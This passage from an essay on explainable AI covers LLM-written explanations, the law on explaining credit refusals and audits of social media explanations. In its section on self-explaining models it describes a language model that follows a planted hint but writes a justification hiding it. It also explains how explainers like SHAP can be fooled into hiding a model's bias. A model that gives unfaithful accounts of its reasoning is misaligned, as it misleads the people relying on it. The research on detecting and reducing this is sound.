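A language model could also turn SHAP scores into prose. The loan officer would not have to read a chart, but would have no new way to check whether the applicant will repay. Participants in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study already had short sentences based on Shapley values, and were no more accurate with that help. A language model can write more fluently and answer follow-up questions, which Suh and colleagues think could help users. They also warn that a language model may invent an answer when asked how another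 model reasoned.

Companies may also use language models to test such texts. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate explanations from the point of view of four kinds of reader, including a manager and an end user. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. This is a cheap way to compare how clear or trustworthy explanations seem. But in the fraud study, participants found joint-marginal explanations the clearest without becoming measurably more accurate, so high ratings can't replace testing whether explanations improve people's decisions.

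### Models that explain themselves

A language model that gives advice can also explain its answer, but the explanation may be plausible and still be wrong about what produced the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question contains the words "Hint: B". The model picks B because of the hint, then writes a persuasive argument for B that does not mention the hint. Li, Guo and colleagues tried to make such explanations more faithful in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026).

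Researchers first ran experiments to find out what affected a model's outputs. In one kind, they deleted part of the input, such as a hint, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the results, so that it would learn to report when a hint had mattered. They also trained a copy to describe which inputs activate a particular pattern inside the model. On patterns it had not seen in training, its descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, compared with 40 for a method that used the model without this training.

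Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. On the same test, a model from a different family scored 70 after similar training. A version almost nine times as large scored 64, or 74 with extra preparation to match its internal numbers to the smaller model's. The reference descriptions came from an automated method that can make mistakes, so the scores measure agreement with that method rather than faithfulness itself.

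Faithfulness of this kind would help a decision-maker in some cases. A doctor who learns that a model's diagnosis depended on a colleague's guess in the notes should give it less weight as a second opinion. It would make little difference in other cases, such as when the model's argument for B is sound and the reader can verify it, whether or not the hint led the model to B. An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when the reader can't check the answer, as with a fluent account of why someone is likely to default on a loan. None of the scores measures whether readers make better decisions.

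### Measuring decisions at work

Laboratory experiments may miss some benefits of explanations because most last less than an hour. A loan officer who sees attributions every day for a year might learn when the model tends to fail. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations could help in this way, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not capture this benefit.

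In *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for measuring results in real use instead. They were building a tool that predicts when a turbine's brake pads will fail and displays SHAP attributions for each alert. Staff use it to decide whether to send technicians up the turbine, which is expensive and can be dangerous. They planned to collect one to three months of data and compare it with data from similar past periods.

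The most promising measure they found was the share of alerts that staff investigate. That share is easy to track, but it would also rise if explanations persuaded staff to investigate false alarms. Comparing the number of brake failures with the number of inspections would be more informative, but only about one brake pad fails each month across all the turbines, so they would learn little from a few months of data.

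Like an experiment without a prediction-only group, a comparison with the past also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model. The company could separate them by showing a random half of the alerts without attributions and recording what technicians find on each visit. It would also have to inspect some turbines that staff had decided to leave alone, to learn which alerts they had wrongly dismissed.

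## What explanations do people affected by a decision receive?

None of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues tabulated showed explanations to the people the models assessed. But in the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. Lenders do this in a letter called an adverse action notice. The letter gives reasons for one decision about one person, so it is a very short local explanation.

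### How attributions become reasons

A lender that uses a machine learning model can turn feature attributions into reasons in four steps:

1. It chooses a reference applicant and computes the attributions. Compared with someone who has neither problem, the refused applicant gets 30 points for late payments and 20 for high debt.
2. It drops any feature that lowered the estimated risk, since that can't be a reason for refusing.
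3. It groups columns that record the same problem and adds up their points.
4. It ranks the groups, keeps the top few and replaces each with a phrase such as "late payments on earlier loans".

The third step is easy to neglect. Suppose the model has two columns for late payments, one for how many there were and one for how recent they were, and each gets 15 points, while debt gets 20. A lender that ranked the columns separately and reported only the top one would name debt, although late payments account for 30 points in total.

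The first step matters even more. The bank would grant a loan to every reference applicant in this table, and all the attributions are correct.

| Reference applicant | Estimated risk | Late payments | High debt | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 10% | 30 | 20 | late payments, then debt |
| late payments only | 30% | 0 | 30 | debt |
| high debt only | 20% | 40 | 0 | late payments |
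| average of approved applicants, half with late payments and none with high debt | 20% | 15 | 25 | debt, then late payments |

The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one method of selecting reasons, so two lenders with the same model could send the same person different letters. The choice of method can harm an applicant if the late payments on their record belong to another customer with the same name. An applicant who receives the letter from the second row has no reason to check their payment record, even though correcting it would have got them the loan. To avoid this, the bank could remove each problem in turn, run the model again and list every problem whose removal changes the decision. With more features or a stricter cut-off, it would also have to try removing combinations of problems.

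The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for adverse decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, the CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with another on the proper use of sample forms for notifying applicants of these decisions. The withdrawal did not change the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but applicants have lost an official statement that a complex model does not excuse lenders from this duty.

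Lenders can buy software to help them explain their models. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that tests new financial technology, evaluated such software with researchers at Stanford. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) examined tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, and several open-source tools. Blattner, Stark and colleagues describe part of this work in a shorter paper with the same title. They examine how the tools affect a lender's ability to find less discriminatory alternatives to its model, and judge the tools by their "usability" for that purpose. A tool could do well on this test without making a refusal letter any clearer to the person who receives it.

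There is little evidence about applicants themselves, and the study of 41 people's preferences among counterfactuals used scenarios instead of real refusals. A lender could learn more by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two letters, one that gives only reasons and one that also describes a change that would have led to approval. It could then count how many recipients of each letter corrected an error in their records or later got a loan.

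### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long debated whether this right included an explanation of a particular decision. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

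The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, the score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided no further information, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already met its obligation.

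CK then went to a court in Vienna, which asked an expert what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each of her characteristics, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

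The Court of Justice held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

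Such an account is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank in the loan example could write that it used the applicant's payment record and debts, and that it would have granted the loan if the debts had not been high. The phrase "actually applied" is also a reason to use attributions that are faithful to the model. If the bank used conditional Shapley values, it might tell the applicant that their number of credit cards had counted against them, even though the model never used that number.

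According to the Court, the main purpose of this information is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The GDPR separately entitles them to see their data and check that it is correct. Someone whose file contains another customer's late payments could find the error in the data and learn from the explanation that it affected the decision.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. Austrian law supported this by generally denying people access to their data where it would compromise such a secret. The Court ruled that national law cannot settle the question in advance. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So if an applicant could work out a lender's rule from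 two counterfactuals, the lender can ask for protection, but it cannot simply refuse to explain.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank might argue that the right does not apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. That argument is weaker if the officer mostly follows the score, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

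### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including systems for credit assessment. It entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already provides this right.

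A feature attribution could supply only part of such an explanation. To describe the model's role, the bank would also have to tell the applicant whether a loan officer reviewed the score, whether the officer could overrule it and what else the officer considered.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must receive | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | refusals of credit and other adverse actions | specific reasons | "Late payments on earlier loans; high debt." |
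| GDPR, Article 15 | solely automated decisions with significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied | "We used your payment record and debts. Without the high debt, we would have granted the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Our model estimated a 60% risk. A loan officer reviewed your file and agreed, because of your late payments and debt." |

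It is unclear when people can begin to use Article 86, but a refused applicant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. The right seems to apply already. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the general application date of 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the right depends on Annex III systems being classified as high-risk, and the Omnibus delayed the rules for that classification to 2 December 2027.

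Some applicants may have to wait longer. The Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Lenders routinely retrain their credit models, and if retraining does not count as a significant change, a bank could keep using an old model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86.

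The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents national consumer groups, wants official guidelines to strengthen the right to explanation. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that companies should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and should give reasons if they refuse to explain one. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise possible violations of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight or biased data. A local explanation would reveal few of these problems. For example, a person who was told "late payments: 30 points" could not tell from this whether the bank had tested its model properly.

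### Why am I seeing this?

Social media platforms also explain individual outputs to the public. The stakes are usually lower than in a loan application, but researchers can test these explanations from outside the company.

Facebook has offered a "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature since 2014. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) used a browser extension to collect about 26,000 ads and their explanations from 35 users over five months. To check whether the explanations were true, they bought ads aimed at the same users and compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen. They completed 96 of these experiments.

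Facebook's explanations of why users saw an ad left out a lot. When the researchers targeted people interested in both instant messaging and mobile phones, the explanation mentioned only one of the two. When an advertiser used information from a data broker, Facebook named the broker but not the type of information, such as income or home ownership. The explanations also always listed location as a possible reason, even when the researchers had not specified one.

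Andreou and colleagues accept that an incomplete explanation may be more useful because it is short, but they criticise how Facebook chose what to show. Facebook gave some kinds of attribute priority over others, and it favoured attributes that many people shared. Suppose an advertiser targets people interested in debt relief, then also requires an interest in music, which almost all of them share. The advertisement still reaches nearly the same people, but the explanation may now mention only music. An advertiser could use this method to hide sensitive or discriminatory targeting.

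According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Facebook updated the feature in 2023 to add a section on the user's own activity, which it generates with machine learning models similar to those that help decide which advertisements people see. If they are not the same models, the section may list activity that had no effect on the decision. This is a version of Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another.

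People cannot easily get the missing information by requesting their data. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) examined what Instagram, TikTok and YouTube provide when users exercise their right of access under the GDPR. None of the three disclosed the targeting parameters of the advertisements it had shown.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. The study used automated accounts, so it had a complete record of what each account had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok explained 34% of its recommended videos with "You commented on similar videos". The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as the video's popularity in the user's country.

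This test can catch only explanations that contradict an account's history. If an account had commented on similar videos, TikTok could give that as the reason even if the recommendation depended on something else, such as how long the user had watched. The explanations for the other 66% of recommendations were therefore not necessarily correct. The figure also comes from one account and may no longer hold. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and often valid only for a short time.

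A developer who gets a strange attribution from SHAP or LIME knows which method and model produced it, but outsiders don't know how TikTok generates its reasons. They therefore can't tell whether the false ones come from a bad approximation of the recommendation system or from a list of stock phrases with little connection to it.

### When the explainer has something to hide

Mansi and colleagues observed that companies have few commercial reasons to help people challenge decisions. A company that must explain its decisions also has a reason to prefer explanations that look harmless. For example, a lender would rather cite an applicant's debt than their neighbourhood. It can often do so without lying, by choosing a convenient reference applicant for comparison or by reporting fewer reasons.

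Lenders also have reasons to give accurate explanations. Someone who corrects an error or pays off a debt may become a profitable customer, and giving a false reason could break the law. An unhelpful explanation does not prove bad faith. In CK's case, the Court of Justice considered that the contradiction might have arisen because Dun & Bradstreet had not sent her the credit profile it had prepared for the phone company, but CK had no way to find that out for herself.

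A company that wanted to deceive people could manipulate the explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that both methods can be made to produce explanations that hide a model's bias. Suppose a bank wants to refuse everyone from a certain district. It adds a step that checks whether a file looks like a real applicant's. The model decides by district if the file looks real and by debt if it doesn't. LIME and KernelSHAP mostly run the model on artificial files, so their explanations attribute its decisions to debt, and the bank can truthfully report that SHAP ranked debt first.

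The researchers showed that a lender could do this, but not that any lender has. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a defence protects applicants only if someone other than the bank can choose and run the explanation method. A dishonest bank would have no reason to use a method that exposes it.

Independent access would make the deception much harder. An auditor could take real applicants' files, change only the district and run the model again. Most of these files would still look real, so the hidden step would be less likely to detect the test. The auditor could also examine the bank's past decisions. If the bank had refused 90% of low-debt applicants from one district and 10% of similar applicants from elsewhere, debt could not account for the difference, whatever the SHAP explanation showed. The bank could not disguise this pattern by treating artificial files differently, because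 the decisions concern real people. The auditor would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a difference in payment records.

Access to documents alone might not be enough. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about high-risk systems through the authorities that supervise the market, but a bank that had hidden a step in its model would be unlikely to describe that step in the documentation. The scores that the Vienna court's expert asked for would be more useful, because they would show how the agency had treated other people under the same rule. CK may have no right to see them, since they contain other people's data. Under the Court's judgment, though, the agency would have to give such protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which could compare her treatment with theirs.
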